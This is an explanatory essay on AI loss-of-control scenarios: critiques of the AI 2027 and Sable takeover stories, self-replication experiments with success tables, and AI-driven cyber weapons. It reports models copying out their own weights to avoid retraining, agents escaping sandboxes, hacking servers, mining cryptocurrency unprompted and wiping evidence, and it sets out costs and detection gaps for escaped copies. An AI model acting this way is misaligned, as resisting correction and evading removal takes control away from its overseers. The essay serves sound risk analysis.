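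Barak finds this story much more realistic than Sable's but doubts that the AI would turn against its makers. When current models misbehave, the misbehaviour usually relates to the task. A model may follow the letter of an instruction but not its spirit, or finish the task by breaking a rule that any user would have wanted it to keep. It generally doesn't pretend to do the task while secretly working towards something unrelated. Barak calls this pattern "bounded misalignment". As long as it holds, one AI can monitor another because they share no secret aim, and adding monitors improves the odds of catching a failure. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, Agent-4 helps to monitor Agent-5 but is on its side.

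Barak's evidence is that models can already carry out long plans. An OpenAI model that refuted the planar unit-distance conjecture, an 80-year-old geometry problem, left a 125-page summary of its chain of reasoning. If ability alone produced scheming, signs of it should have appeared by now. Barak concedes that testing for scheming is difficult and will get harder as models become more aware of their situation. The claim concerns the models of mid-2026, and the attack on Hugging Face that July is an obvious case to check it against.

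He also expects warning signs on the road to an Agent-4. But *AI 2027* has warning signs too, and the committee goes ahead despite them. Warning signs would help only if they were clear enough to persuade people who are afraid of losing a race. That depends partly on how future models think. In the story, Agent-3 and its successors reason in long strings of numbers that people cannot read. The AI Futures Project says that if the first AI systems to automate research still think in mostly faithful English, misalignment will be much easier to notice and the story should be more optimistic.

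Lifland acknowledges that little supports the misalignment in the plot. The scenario reflects the view the team started with, and he said on AXRP that nothing like the numerical forecasts of AI progress exists for alignment. He recalls giving Agent-4's particular goals a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. The slowdown ending isn't robust either. The team tried to write one that would turn out well even if alignment took much longer than a pause of two or three months, but they couldn't find a realistic way for the geopolitics to allow it.

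### How the forecast has fared

The AI Futures Project has graded its own predictions twice. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, was 74.5% in mid-2025 instead of the predicted 85%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion. By the summer of 2026, the AI Futures Project put overall progress at 70–90% of the scenario's pace.

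The authors moved their expected dates later during 2025 and then earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. Staff at FutureSearch, a forecasting firm, had studied the scenario before publication and found it far-fetched. A year later, the firm wrote that many of the scenario's specific predictions looked "scarily close" to reality.

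A simple version of the summer 2026 forecast shows how sensitive such dates are. Let *u* be the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, so *u* = 1 means no help. The model assumes that *u* − 1 keeps doubling at a constant rate. Kokotajlo's median estimates are that *u* was 2 in mid-2026, that *u* − 1 doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to *u* = 20. On these estimates, *u* − 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log2(19) ≈ 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in spring 2028.

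The starting value is uncertain, though. The AI Futures Project also cites a study in which the evaluation group METR measured a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2. METR thinks these figures are too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. If *u* starts at 1.2, *u* − 1 would need about 6.6 doublings, and the date would move to spring 2029. A fivefold disagreement about how much AI helps today changes the date by only a year, provided that the doubling continues. The forecasts also assume that governments and companies do nothing to slow progress.

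The scenario's clearest miss was China. Its government starts merging the country's AI projects in mid-2026 in the story, but the AI Futures Project found no sign of this. In the plot, the merger and the theft together make DeepCent the close rival that the committee fears. But the authors also underestimated how close the American race would be. They put other companies three to nine months behind OpenBrain, while the AI Futures Project later estimated that the leaders were no more than two months apart. A real committee might therefore have feared an American rival even if no Chinese company was close.

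These grades are good evidence about the first half of the story but almost none about the second. They cover benchmarks, revenue, computing power and the general course of the industry up to mid-2026, a period that AI 2027 described as far better grounded than what follows. The misaligned Agent-4 doesn't appear until September 2027. An accurate forecast of faster coding makes the timetable more credible, but it doesn't make Agent-4's betrayal any more likely.

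### Sable and the cure

Yudkowsky and Soares tell a faster story, which Barak summarises. Sable, an AI, develops the desire to escape and take over. It manipulates its own training to reinforce this desire, and eventually copies itself out of its developer's systems. Then it creates a virus. People desperate for a cure give Sable computing power and access to physical resources, which it uses to become more intelligent. In the end it pursues its goals with robots and nanotechnology, and Earth becomes uninhabitable for humans.

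The developer loses control of Sable when its copies escape, and humanity loses control a little later, when people frightened by the virus hand over computers and laboratories. That decision makes the takeover possible. It may be the cleverest part of the story, because it addresses Lifland's objection that an escaped AI has too few chips to keep up with its rivals. The virus leads people to give Sable chips that it would otherwise have to seize.

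Barak criticises the story for relying on a discontinuous jump in capability. Without the jump, Sable would face other AI systems almost as capable, some of them presumably working for the defence. Barak also recommends early detection of new viruses and much faster vaccine development, mainly as protection against terrorists and natural pandemics. Those measures would weaken Sable's position too, because its power over people depends on being their only source of a cure.

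### Barak's hot mess

Barak, who works at OpenAI and Harvard but writes in a personal capacity, thinks a "hot mess" of many factors is more likely than either the Sable or the Agent-4 story. The essay covers five overlapping kinds of bad outcome. People could use AI to cause a catastrophe, or misaligned AI could disempower humanity. A small group could use AI to seize power inside a democracy. Authoritarian countries could gain the upper hand over democratic ones. The fifth is the hot mess, which Barak compares to Europe's slide into the First World War.

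The rough example begins with job losses that the public blames on AI. Opposition slows the construction of data centres, computing power becomes scarce, and companies reserve it for their most lucrative clients. Then terrorists use AI in a serious but not catastrophic attack. The US government panics and bars all new models from general release. From then on, the best AI exists only inside the companies and the national security agencies. Rumours spread about what it can do, encouraged by one or two cases in which an internal model acted in the outside world without authority. China stops publishing its models and starts a secret programme. Eventually one side believes it has a large but temporary advantage and cannot resist striking first.

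This story requires less of AI than any of the others. No system has to scheme, and one or two unauthorised actions are enough to feed the rumours. It may not count as loss of control at all, since people make every important decision, including the last. The step from rivalry to a first strike is the least convincing, because a nuclear power would normally expect retaliation. Elsewhere in the essay, Barak gives a possible motive, which is that countries with nuclear weapons might fear that AI-built defences will soon make their arsenals useless, and strike while they still can.

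In Barak's example, the ban on general release is meant as a safety measure, but it turns a limited attack into a secret arms race. Barak argues more broadly that remedies for one family of risks can worsen another. Restricting the best models to trusted users makes misuse harder, but it also concentrates power and hides the models from public scrutiny.

Barak does take a slower form of misalignment seriously. In this form, one AI system changes continuously as it helps with its own development, rather than separate models each building the next. It would be a remarkable coincidence if the system's misalignment stayed exactly constant, so it will either grow or shrink. In *AI 2027*, misalignment grows with every model after Agent-2. Barak believes that investing in existing methods can make it shrink, but accepts that this remains to be seen. The two sides agree that an AI system's small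 faults matter a great deal once it helps build its successor, but disagree about whether those faults will grow or shrink.

### The stories side by side

The stories differ mainly in how fast AI improves, whether one system or many take over, and whether the takeover is deliberate or gradual.

| Story | Speed | One system or many | Deliberate or gradual | Decision that opens the way | When people lose control |
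|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, whimper | Slow, with a fast finish | Many | Gradual | Relying on measurable targets | No identifiable date |
| Christiano, bang | Slow build-up, sudden collapse | Many | Gradual, then deliberate | Automating until nobody can manage without it | Before the crisis that reveals it |
| *AI 2027*, race ending | About nine months from superhuman coder to superintelligence | One, which later merges with a Chinese rival | Deliberate, but it looks gradual | The 6–4 vote | End of 2027 |
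| Sable, as Barak tells it | A sudden jump | One, in many copies | Deliberate | Giving Sable resources to find a cure | Soon after the escape |
| Barak, hot mess | Several years | Many, with people in charge | Gradual | Barring new models from general release | Possibly never; people start the war |

The faster a takeover unfolds, the fewer chances people get to correct course. In Christiano's first ending, people can make repeated corrections, although each one works less well than the last. The committee in *AI 2027* gets one real chance, with a rival two months behind.

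How a takeover could be stopped depends on how many AI systems are involved. If OpenBrain had switched off Agent-4 in October 2027, that particular takeover would have ended. Christiano's world has no equivalent switch, where AI systems already run the police, the companies and the army. Lifland now thinks the OpenBrain scenario should have had several companies in close competition. Steven Veld wrote such a version, *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, which opens in 2027 with a four-way race. Lifland told AXRP that several evenly matched companies would make it harder for any one of them to seize power, and that AI systems from rival companies might help to watch for rogue ones. But the companies would also be racing, and their AIs might cooperate if all of them were misaligned.

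A deliberate takeover can look like a gradual one to the people living through it. In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 has a plan, but people see a series of sensible decisions to rely on a very good adviser. An observer might find it hard to tell whether they were living in that story or in Christiano's first ending until the biological weapons appeared.

*AI 2027* depicts a misaligned AI using weapons to kill everyone, but its authors are not sure this would happen. Lifland, one of them, puts the chance that a misaligned AI in control would kill everyone at less than 50%, and many of the others were close to 50% when they wrote the scenario. Keeping people alive would only slow the AI's industrial expansion a little, so an AI that cared about them even slightly might do it. Lifland is much more confident that once misaligned AI systems are running everything and everyone defers to them, what happens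 to humanity is up to the AI.

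## How might an AI escape onto the internet and stay there?

In the takeover stories, Sable copies itself out of its developer's systems, while Agent-4 does better by staying. An AI that left would need somewhere to run, a way to pay for it, and a way to stay there once people started looking for it. Researchers have begun to test some of these steps.

People use "rogue AI" loosely to mean several different things. In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (2026), Oliver Sourbut distinguishes breaking in, breaking out, full escape and infiltration from inside. Breaking in means gaining unauthorised access to other people's computers, by technical means or by trickery. Criminals do this every day, and Sourbut estimates that it costs trillions of dollars a year worldwide, but he considers the problem largely manageable. Breaking out means leaving a closed environment that people built to hold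 the AI.

In July 2026, OpenAI's models left their sandbox during a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face. According to Loughborough University's *AI models ‘escaping’ test lab isn’t evidence of rogue AI*, they were looking for information that might help them finish the test. In October, Sourbut described full escape and infiltration as still hypothetical but "perhaps nearby".

A developer can still switch off an AI that has broken out of its sandbox, but not one that has fully escaped. After a breakout, the agent may be active all over the internet while its weights stay on the developer's servers, so shutting the model down there stops the agent everywhere. After a full escape, this no longer works because copies are running on machines the developer doesn't control.

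### The scenario and its stages

METR described this danger in 2024 as "rogue replication", meaning AI agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown. Air, Volkov and colleagues recount this history in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), which reports experiments at Palisade Research. The idea has since reached a wider audience. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, subtitled its 2026 report *Sovereign Agents* "The Pathway to Irreversible Loss of Control".

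In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned of a network of compromised machines run by AI, perhaps six to twelve months away. Criminals have run such networks, known as botnets, for decades, but always with a person giving the orders. The Associated Press's *Worries About an AI Internet Takeover Gain New Urgency Among Doomsday Scenarios* (2026) reported the same month that researchers and experts found it increasingly plausible that an AI could break away and follow its own agenda.

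The AI has to leave its developer's systems, find computers and money, copy itself onto those computers, and survive attempts to remove it. A threat model has to show that a single system could plausibly complete all four stages. So far, the evidence for different stages comes from different systems, and it is much stronger for copying than for the other stages.

### Leaving the developer's systems

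Sandboxes no longer seem to be much of an obstacle for the best models. Anthropic reported in 2026 that its Mythos model had found and exploited real security flaws on its own and had escaped from a sandbox. But Air and colleagues point out that the escape did not involve moving any model weights.

Moving the weights of a leading model is harder, partly because the files are large. A model with 500 billion parameters takes up about a terabyte if each parameter needs two bytes. Uploading that much over a slow home connection of 10 megabits per second takes more than nine days. A company's data centre has far faster connections, but its security staff can watch for transfers of that size, and some AI companies have begun to add safeguards against them.

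An AI with openly published weights can skip this stage, since anyone can already download it. In some of the Palisade experiments, the agent noticed that the model it was supposed to copy was publicly available and, without anyone suggesting it, downloaded the model instead of copying it from the original machine. A closed model might also set up a different, smaller model to carry on its work. It would then have to give its own aims to a successor, the same problem Agent-4 had with Agent-5.

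Air and colleagues cite several experiments on whether an AI would try to escape, which is a separate question from whether it could. In one, Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. Given the chance, the model copied out its own weights in 35–80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the control condition. Another group found that more than half of the models they tested tried to replicate themselves when given access to a cluster of servers and put under operational pressure.

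Researchers set up these situations to bring out the behaviour. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) saw no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its tests up to 2025. Air and colleagues conclude that current systems may not yet have a lasting motivation to replicate, but they expect instrumental convergence to change this as companies train models to pursue long-term goals.

Some sceptics think it is misleading to describe AI as escaping. One, quoted in Fortune (2026), said that the agents in a case involving Anthropic "were just doing exactly what human beings told them to do". Oli Buckley, a cybersecurity professor at Loughborough, similarly denies that the Hugging Face attack was evidence of rogue AI. This is a fair objection to claims that a model trying to pass a test wanted freedom. It is less reassuring about the danger, because an agent could leave its developer's systems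 just to complete an ordinary task, and people would still have to find and remove any working copies it left behind.

### Finding computers and money

An escaped AI could rent computers or hijack them. Renting enough computing power to run a smaller model is affordable. Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model from Alibaba with 122 billion parameters, runs on two of Nvidia's H100 chips, which Air and colleagues price at $5–8 an hour for the pair. Running one copy continuously would cost roughly $3,600–5,800 a month. A newer, smaller model, Qwen3.6-27B, needs a single A100 chip at $1–2 an hour, or about $700–1,400 a month.

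It is less clear how an AI would earn that much. *Personality self-replicators* (2026), by the pseudonymous writer eggsyntax, describes experiments in which AI agents try to fund themselves through prediction markets, gig work, new cryptocurrencies or job applications. Many fail, but some succeed. Eggsyntax expects agents to compete well at tasks they can do, because they can work for much less than a person.

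That comparison leaves out competition from other AI. A legitimate company can run the same model on thousands of chips at a lower cost per task, so an escaped copy paying retail prices for computing power would struggle to undercut it and would probably earn little from honest work. Fraud and theft avoid this problem, but they give banks and the police a reason to look for the culprit.

Hijacked computers cost nothing, but few would be suitable. The machine must have chips with enough memory to run the model, and Air and colleagues acknowledge that only a small fraction of servers on the internet do. It must also be reachable and badly secured. They think finding such machines is probably the main bottleneck for self-replication outside the laboratory, and they did not test this step. But they argue that capable models are shrinking and the number of suitable servers is growing.

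An AI agent may already have taken computing power during development. A team affiliated with Alibaba investigated a burst of security alerts from its training servers, with traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first treated it as an ordinary security incident, then found signs that its own agent was responsible. The agent had also opened a connection to an outside computer, and according to the team's report, no prompt had asked for any of this. The details are uncertain because they come from PJ Media's *Cases of AI Agents 'Freeing Themselves' and Going Rogue* (2026), an opinion piece that relies on another outlet's account of the report. Even if they are right, mining cryptocurrency on the developer's own servers does not show that an agent could pay for servers elsewhere.

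### Copying itself

The earliest broad measurement of replication skills was RepliBench, which Black and colleagues at AISI published in 2025. Its 20 families of tasks cover obtaining resources, getting a model's weights out, installing them on new computers and persisting there. The best result Air and colleagues quote is for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored above 50% on 15 of the 20.

That score is more generous than it sounds, because the model gets ten tries at each task and passes if any one succeeds. If the tries are independent, a model with a 7% chance of success on each try will pass just over half the time. RepliBench also tested each skill separately, never the whole sequence. AISI later reported that measured replication ability had risen from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

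Other researchers had tested the copying step by itself. In 2025, Pan and colleagues gave a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model direct access to a second machine, and it copied itself there in 70% of attempts. Nobody had shown an AI breaking into the second machine before copying itself there.

Air and colleagues combined the steps in May 2026. In most of their runs, an agent worked on one simulated machine, connected through an isolated network to another that hosted a deliberately insecure web application. A single prompt told the agent to break into the second machine and install a working copy of an AI model there, along with the software that lets the model use tools. No person helped after that. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered requests. The team did more than 1,000 runs, and the main results for a first copy are below.

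| Model doing the work | Weights it copied | Refused | Working copies in the remaining runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 36 | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 6 of 43 | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 4 of 40 | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 3 of 50 | 0 of 47 (0%) |
| GPT-5.1 | Qwen3.5-122B | 42 of 127 | 0 of 85 (0%) |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 46 of 82 | 12 of 36 (33%) |
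| Qwen3.5-35B | Its own | 1 of 26 | 0 of 25 (0%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 77 of 124 | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Its own | 0 of 31 | 4 of 31 (13%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 11 of 59 | 16 of 48 (33%) |

The Claude and GPT models installed copies of Qwen instead of themselves, because their own weights were out of reach on their developers' servers. The 81% for Claude Opus 4.6 therefore measures how well it can break into a vulnerable server and set up another developer's model. Only the Qwen models made copies of themselves, and the best of them succeeded in a third of the runs it didn't refuse.

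The 33% results for Qwen3.6-27B and GPT-5.4 are not directly comparable, although Air and colleagues write that Qwen3.6-27B "matches" GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 had to install about 119 gigabytes of weights, while Qwen3.6-27B installed its own much smaller files. The Qwen models could also hand the copying to a second agent, which the closed models did not do. The small number of runs also makes the success rates uncertain. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 29 of 36 runs, so its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 65% to 90%.

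The improvement over time is harder to dismiss, because successive Claude models did the same task. The success rate rose from 6% for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, to 81% for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Hardly any of the gain between Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 came from better hacking. Claude Opus 4.5 took full control of the target in all 37 of the runs it didn't refuse, but produced a working copy in only six. Claude Opus 4.6 took control in 35 of 36 and produced a working copy in 29. The newer model was better at installing and running a large model on an unfamiliar machine. This is ordinary systems administration, and customers want AI agents to be good at it, so developers can hardly avoid making their models better at this part of replication.

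The percentages leave out refusals, which makes sense for a measure of ability. If refusals count as failures, the rate for GPT-5.4 drops from 33% to 15%. But refusals offer limited protection against a deliberate attacker. The Qwen models refused inconsistently, and people who have a model's weights can remove its safety training. A scenario in which an AI escapes on its own initiative already assumes that the AI is willing.

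A copy is more worrying if it can make further copies. To test whether copies could do this, Air and colleagues saved the state of machines on which Qwen3.5-122B had installed itself and started new runs from there, against targets with different flaws. The success rate was 19% for the first copy, 9% for the second and 6% for the third. The differences partly reflect the different targets, so they don't show that copies get worse with each generation.

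The team also tried a full chain without restarting anything. They rented four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and gave Qwen3.6-27B one prompt on the Canadian machine. The model broke into the American machine and installed a copy of itself there. That copy did the same to the Finnish machine, and the copy in Finland did the same to the Indian one. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the researchers stopped it while the last copy was still able to continue.

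### What the tests leave out

Air and colleagues list most of the gaps themselves. Each target had a single, easy flaw and none of a company's usual defences, such as software that detects intruders. The targets also stored login details for the underlying machine in places where real web applications rarely keep them. The prompt named the target, so the agent never had to search for one. In the chain across continents, the researchers set up each machine to find the next victim under the same name and made sure every victim had a suitable chip.

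The largest model copied so far has 122 billion parameters. Nobody has shown an AI copying frontier-sized weights onto hijacked machines, let alone getting them out of a guarded data centre first. In every run, a person had told the agent to replicate, so the results don't show whether it would do so unasked.

They respond that break-in skills are improving independently of this work, and that their main contribution concerns what happens after the break-in. This is partly reasonable. Nobody fine-tuned the models for replication, so the rates could be higher with more effort, and all the models tested came out before May 2026. But they conclude that autonomous self-replication is "no longer hypothetical", and the results support this only for machines that researchers prepared for the purpose.

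A more recent set of tests adds little on this point. In *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models a 35-item replication test. The items again cover separate skills, such as finding the model's files, copying them between machines and starting the model somewhere else. Huang and colleagues estimate replication ability by adding up the success rates on these sub-tasks, without an end-to-end run.

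The result then goes into a broader score for loss of control:

score = M × C × E

Here M stands for misaligned motive, C for harmful capability and E for the ability to evade monitoring, each between 0 and 1. Replication is one of two tests of autonomy, and autonomy is one of three parts of C, so replication makes up a sixth of C. The overall scores ranged from 0.06 to 0.17. These look low partly because each is the product of three fractions. A model that scored 0.55 on all three factors would get about 0.17.

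Huang and colleagues found that the scores correlated strongly (0.84) with how often the models failed in simulated risk scenarios. This is some evidence that the three factors together are informative, but a model with a low overall score could still be very good at replicating. The tests covered models such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, which were no longer the leading ones when the paper appeared in November 2026.

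As the measured ability of AI models to replicate autonomously rose, companies gave it less weight in their safety policies. Anthropic's policy once treated autonomous replication as a trigger for stricter safeguards. Air and colleagues note that the company downgraded it to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and dropped it from the policy's thresholds for stricter safeguards in 2026. OpenAI moved it from the capabilities it tracks to a research category, so it no longer holds up a release.

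### An agent that rents its brain

An easier kind of replication doesn't require copying a model's weights. Since early 2026 many people have used OpenClaw, an open-source program that turns a language model into a long-running assistant. A few text files hold everything specific to each assistant, such as its personality and instructions, and sometimes its history and to-do list. The model runs elsewhere, and the assistant connects to it over the internet and pays per use.

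Such an agent could spread by copying its text files to another server and starting the program there. *Personality self-replicators*, by Eggsyntax, gives a harmless example. Alice tells her assistant to make a copy of itself, and while she sleeps it uses her account with a hosting company to rent a server and start a second assistant with the same personality. The copy becomes a problem when nobody is monitoring it any more, or when it starts running scams. The paper credits RepliBench with describing the threat first.

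The files that define an agent come to about 50 kilobytes. With a generous allowance for memory and notes, they might reach a megabyte, which is a millionth of the size of a large model's weights and takes about a second to upload. The server needs no special chips. This removes the hardware problem almost completely, so a much less capable system could spread.

In exchange, the agent depends on whoever provides the model. A company such as OpenAI or Anthropic could detect and refuse the agent's requests, which would stop every copy that relied on that company. In March 2026 eggsyntax thought that only the most sophisticated models could sustain a long-running agent, which would leave a handful of companies in a strong position to stop one. But an agent can switch to another provider, and open-weight models hosted by someone who doesn't vet users will eventually be good enough to sustain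 it.

This could become a problem even if the agents don't want to spread. Agents edit their own files, so copies will differ a little, and the versions that happen to be better at persisting will become more common. Eggsyntax worries that this evolution could speed things up once it starts. It could also come to nothing, since most random changes to a working program make it worse and many lineages in nature die out.

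Eggsyntax expects such agents to run scams, phish, send spam and waste computing power, and compares them to computer viruses rather than to a takeover. By Stix and colleagues' definitions, that would be a deviation or, at worst, a bounded loss of control. This version of the escape scenario requires the least AI capability, so it is likely to happen first.

### Surviving removal

Staying on the internet for a year while people try to remove every copy is much harder for an AI than staying there for an afternoon. None of the replication experiments tested whether an AI could survive such efforts, because nobody was defending the machines.

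Air and colleagues list signs of a copied model that defenders could look for, including huge file transfers and unusual activity on expensive chips, but explain why these may be hard to spot in practice. Companies that work with AI routinely move large models around, and in the experiments the agents set up each copy a little differently, so there was no fixed pattern to search for. A new copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make, while a typical company takes ten days to notice an intruder, according to a 2024 report by the security firm Mandiant.

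An AI's ability to spread by copying itself depends heavily on the supply of weak targets. Suppose each copy makes *n* attempts to spread before somebody removes it, and each attempt succeeds with probability *p*. Each copy then produces *n* × *p* new ones on average, and the population grows only if that number is greater than 1. A copy that lasts ten days could make 240 attempts of an hour each. At the 6% success rate of the third copy in the Palisade tests, each copy would produce about 14 more in that time, and the population would grow very quickly.

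But that assumes an endless supply of servers as easy to enter as the ones in the laboratory. If only one attempt in a hundred finds such a server, *p* falls to 0.06%, each copy produces 0.14 new ones on average, and the outbreak dies out. Detection might also take much less than ten days, since the owner of a server with costly chips would probably notice that something else was using them. The experiments don't show which case is more realistic, because they didn't include the search for targets.

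Cloud companies have the most direct power over an escaped AI because they can switch off a server it rents. Eggsyntax thinks this works well against an agent that is visible on the open web and uses an ordinary host. It works less well if the agent hides on the dark web or spreads itself over a distributed system that no single company runs. A project called Moltbunker claimed to offer AI agents such a refuge. Eggsyntax suspects it was a cryptocurrency scam but finds it plausible that somebody will build a real one. Banks can also block an agent's cards, though cryptocurrency is harder to stop. In *Personality self-replicators*, removal ranges from easy to very difficult, with agents that use open-source models on uncontrolled hosts at the difficult end.

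Ordinary malware gives some idea of how hard an escaped AI could be to remove. In 2021 police forces from eight countries jointly seized servers used by the Emotet malware and made arrests, but within a year it was spreading again. Human criminals could rebuild Emotet, while an escaped AI would have to do the rebuilding itself. Agents may at least be able to hide what they have done. Fortune reported in August 2026 that agents based on Mythos had created fake profiles and attacked service providers during AISI's tests, then wiped the evidence.

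*Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* gives the most pessimistic account of removing a rogue AI. In it, a participant describes a game held in Washington and based on *AI 2027*, whose players included well-known AI thinkers and current or former officials. In the game, the AI went rogue so conspicuously that the players agreed to an international shutdown and unplugged the servers. This took a few months, and by then a very intelligent AI was hiding on a few scattered computers. At the end, the players largely agreed that it would find some way to expand its power again.

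The game revealed a step that planners forget, the months between the alarm and the shutdown, but it can't show that the hiding place is realistic. The players assumed a superintelligence that fits on a few computers, whereas today's most capable models need large amounts of specialised hardware. Lifland argues that an escaped AI would soon fall behind for lack of chips, and this applies even more to an AI that has to stay hidden. A small model is easy to hide but limited in what it can do, and a large one running at full strength would draw attention through the power and chips it used.

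That trade-off protects people only while small models remain weak. Qwen3.6-27B, the model that crossed three continents, meets the research group Epoch AI's definition of a model small enough to run on a high-end home graphics card. Home computers with such cards far outnumber badly secured data-centre servers, and home users don't employ security staff.

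## Could a cyber weapon built by people slip out of their control?

A government can also deliberately release an AI agent onto other people's computers as an autonomous cyber weapon, then find that it can't call the agent back. This scenario doesn't require the AI to escape or to have any aim its makers didn't give it.

*Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (Dubber and Lazar, 2025) describes a cyber weapon that could slip out of human control, an AI agent that plans and carries out military cyber operations without human help. Dubber and Lazar think AI safety researchers have overlooked this threat because they mostly write about a future superintelligence and stay vague about how it would do damage. They think military ethicists have overlooked it too, because they mostly write about armed robots. A rogue robot would soon run out of fuel,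 ammunition or maintenance, so it would resemble an industrial accident more than a catastrophe. A MAICA is software, so it doesn't have these limits and can copy itself.

### Could a state build one, and would it?

Security specialists often divide a cyberattack into seven stages, from scouting the target to achieving the goal. Dubber and Lazar found prototypes or real cases of AI helping at each stage. The last stage, where the system has to decide for itself what to do once inside, was the weakest. They knew of no fully autonomous weapon in use, but thought the remaining problem was mostly joining the parts together.

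Joining parts together can be hard because the chance of failure grows with each stage. An agent that completed each of seven stages 80% of the time would complete all seven in only about 21% of attempts, if the stages were independent. Still, later evidence supports Dubber and Lazar. A year after they wrote, agents in Palisade's self-replication tests joined several of these stages together, though only against easy targets.

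Dubber and Lazar give two reasons why states would want such weapons. Threatening a rival's electricity, fuel and water is a powerful way to coerce it. An agent could also be a "cyber dead hand" that retaliates by itself if an enemy destroys the government or cuts the country off from the internet. This might appeal to smaller states that can't afford nuclear weapons. Dubber and Lazar expect an arms race in which states deploy these agents before testing them properly.

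The dead hand deters an enemy only if the enemy knows about it and believes it works. But a secret software flaw loses its value once a state reveals it, as Dubber and Lazar themselves point out when explaining why arms control would fail. This would be less of a problem for an agent that could find new flaws as it went along, but its owner would still have to convince rivals without a demonstration. If a state did build a dead hand, it would be the most worrying kind of cyber weapon for loss of control, because it has to keep working when its owners can't reach it.

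States also have reasons not to release a worm, a malicious program that spreads from one computer to another by itself. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Halstead and Righetti (2026) write that a worm can hit the state that released it or its allies, that it can cause a diplomatic crisis, and that conventional weapons are often more effective. Halstead and Righetti know of no destructive worm that Russia has released since 2017. But a state might still build a cyber weapon and keep it in reserve, and Dubber and Lazar allow that an agent could get out during development.

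### Why recall would be difficult

A single copy of an agent in one data centre is easy to switch off. Dubber and Lazar worry about an agent that has spread copies across many countries, or that runs in pieces on many machines with spares of each piece. If defenders removed some pieces, the rest would replace them. Nobody could be certain that every piece had been found, and getting rid of the agent might mean rebuilding large parts of the world's telecommunications.

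They concede that a model spread over distant machines would run slowly, but consider this an engineering problem that well-funded states could solve within a few years. They also argue that such large files need not give the agent away, since thieves have taken hundreds of gigabytes from companies such as AT&T and the health insurer Anthem without anyone noticing in time. This only partly answers the concern about detection, because a working agent keeps using somebody's chips and electricity after the files have been copied, and that use could expose it.

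The builders would have an advantage over other defenders, since they could give the weapon an off switch or an expiry date. But an off switch has to reach every copy, and an enemy might find it first. An outsider found the one in WannaCry, a worm that North Korea apparently released in May 2017 to raise money. The worm infected about 230,000 computers in roughly seven hours before Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, found the switch in its code and triggered it. A switch that required a secret key would be harder for outsiders to use, but it still couldn't stop copies that had lost contact with the builders, and a dead hand is meant to keep operating after contact is lost.

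Flaws in WannaCry's code lead Hutchins to suspect that it leaked before its makers were ready, which would mean they lost control of it before deciding to use it.

### NotPetya

The better precedent for a weapon that spread too far is NotPetya, which the Russian military released in June 2017. The White House called it "reckless and indiscriminate" and part of the Kremlin's effort to destabilise Ukraine. According to Halstead and Righetti, its makers designed it to confine the damage to Ukraine, but it spread to other countries and harmed companies in Russia.

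The shipping company Maersk had the affected software on a single computer in its Ukrainian operation. That was enough to close ports worldwide (Axios, *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation*, 2018). Maersk said it spent up to $300 million replacing tens of thousands of PCs and servers (Fortune, 2018).

Estimates of NotPetya's total cost vary. The only academic study that Halstead and Righetti found, by Crosignani and colleagues, counted $1.8 billion in direct losses at eight companies outside Ukraine and another $7.3 billion in lost revenue further down their supply chains. Together these losses come to about $12.4 billion in 2026 dollars, though competitors may have picked up some of the lost sales. Adding losses in Ukraine brings the total to roughly $17 billion. A cruder method, based on a claim by Ukraine's finance minister, gives $2.6 billion. Halstead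 and Righetti settle on about $10 billion for NotPetya and about $1 billion for WannaCry.

Axios cites an estimate by the security firm ESET that 80% of the damage was in Ukraine. That share probably refers to infected machines rather than money. Even by the $17 billion figure, Ukraine bore only about a quarter of the cost, so bystanders seem to have paid most of it.

NotPetya shows that a state can release a cyber weapon and fail to confine it to the target. But companies got rid of the worm by rebuilding their machines, and a patch for the flaw it exploited already existed. The danger did not persist, although the damage far exceeded what Stix and colleagues classify as a deviation.

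### What an adaptive agent would add

NotPetya was a fixed program, so a single fix could close the same route on every computer, whereas a worm controlled by an AI agent can look for another route. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a worm of this kind built by researchers at the University of Toronto. It works out a separate attack for each machine and runs open-weight models on the computers it takes over. According to Goldman's *A new AI-powered computer worm* (2026), it exploited nearly three-quarters of a simulated network. The Toronto team has restricted access to the code.

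*'You can't patch your way out of it'* (Page, 2026) reports that some experts do not think the result is cause for panic. One reason for doubt is that the models in Palisade's tests needed expensive chips and were vastly larger than WannaCry and NotPetya, which were each a few hundred kilobytes and ran on ordinary office computers. An adaptive worm could therefore run its model on only some of the machines it infected.

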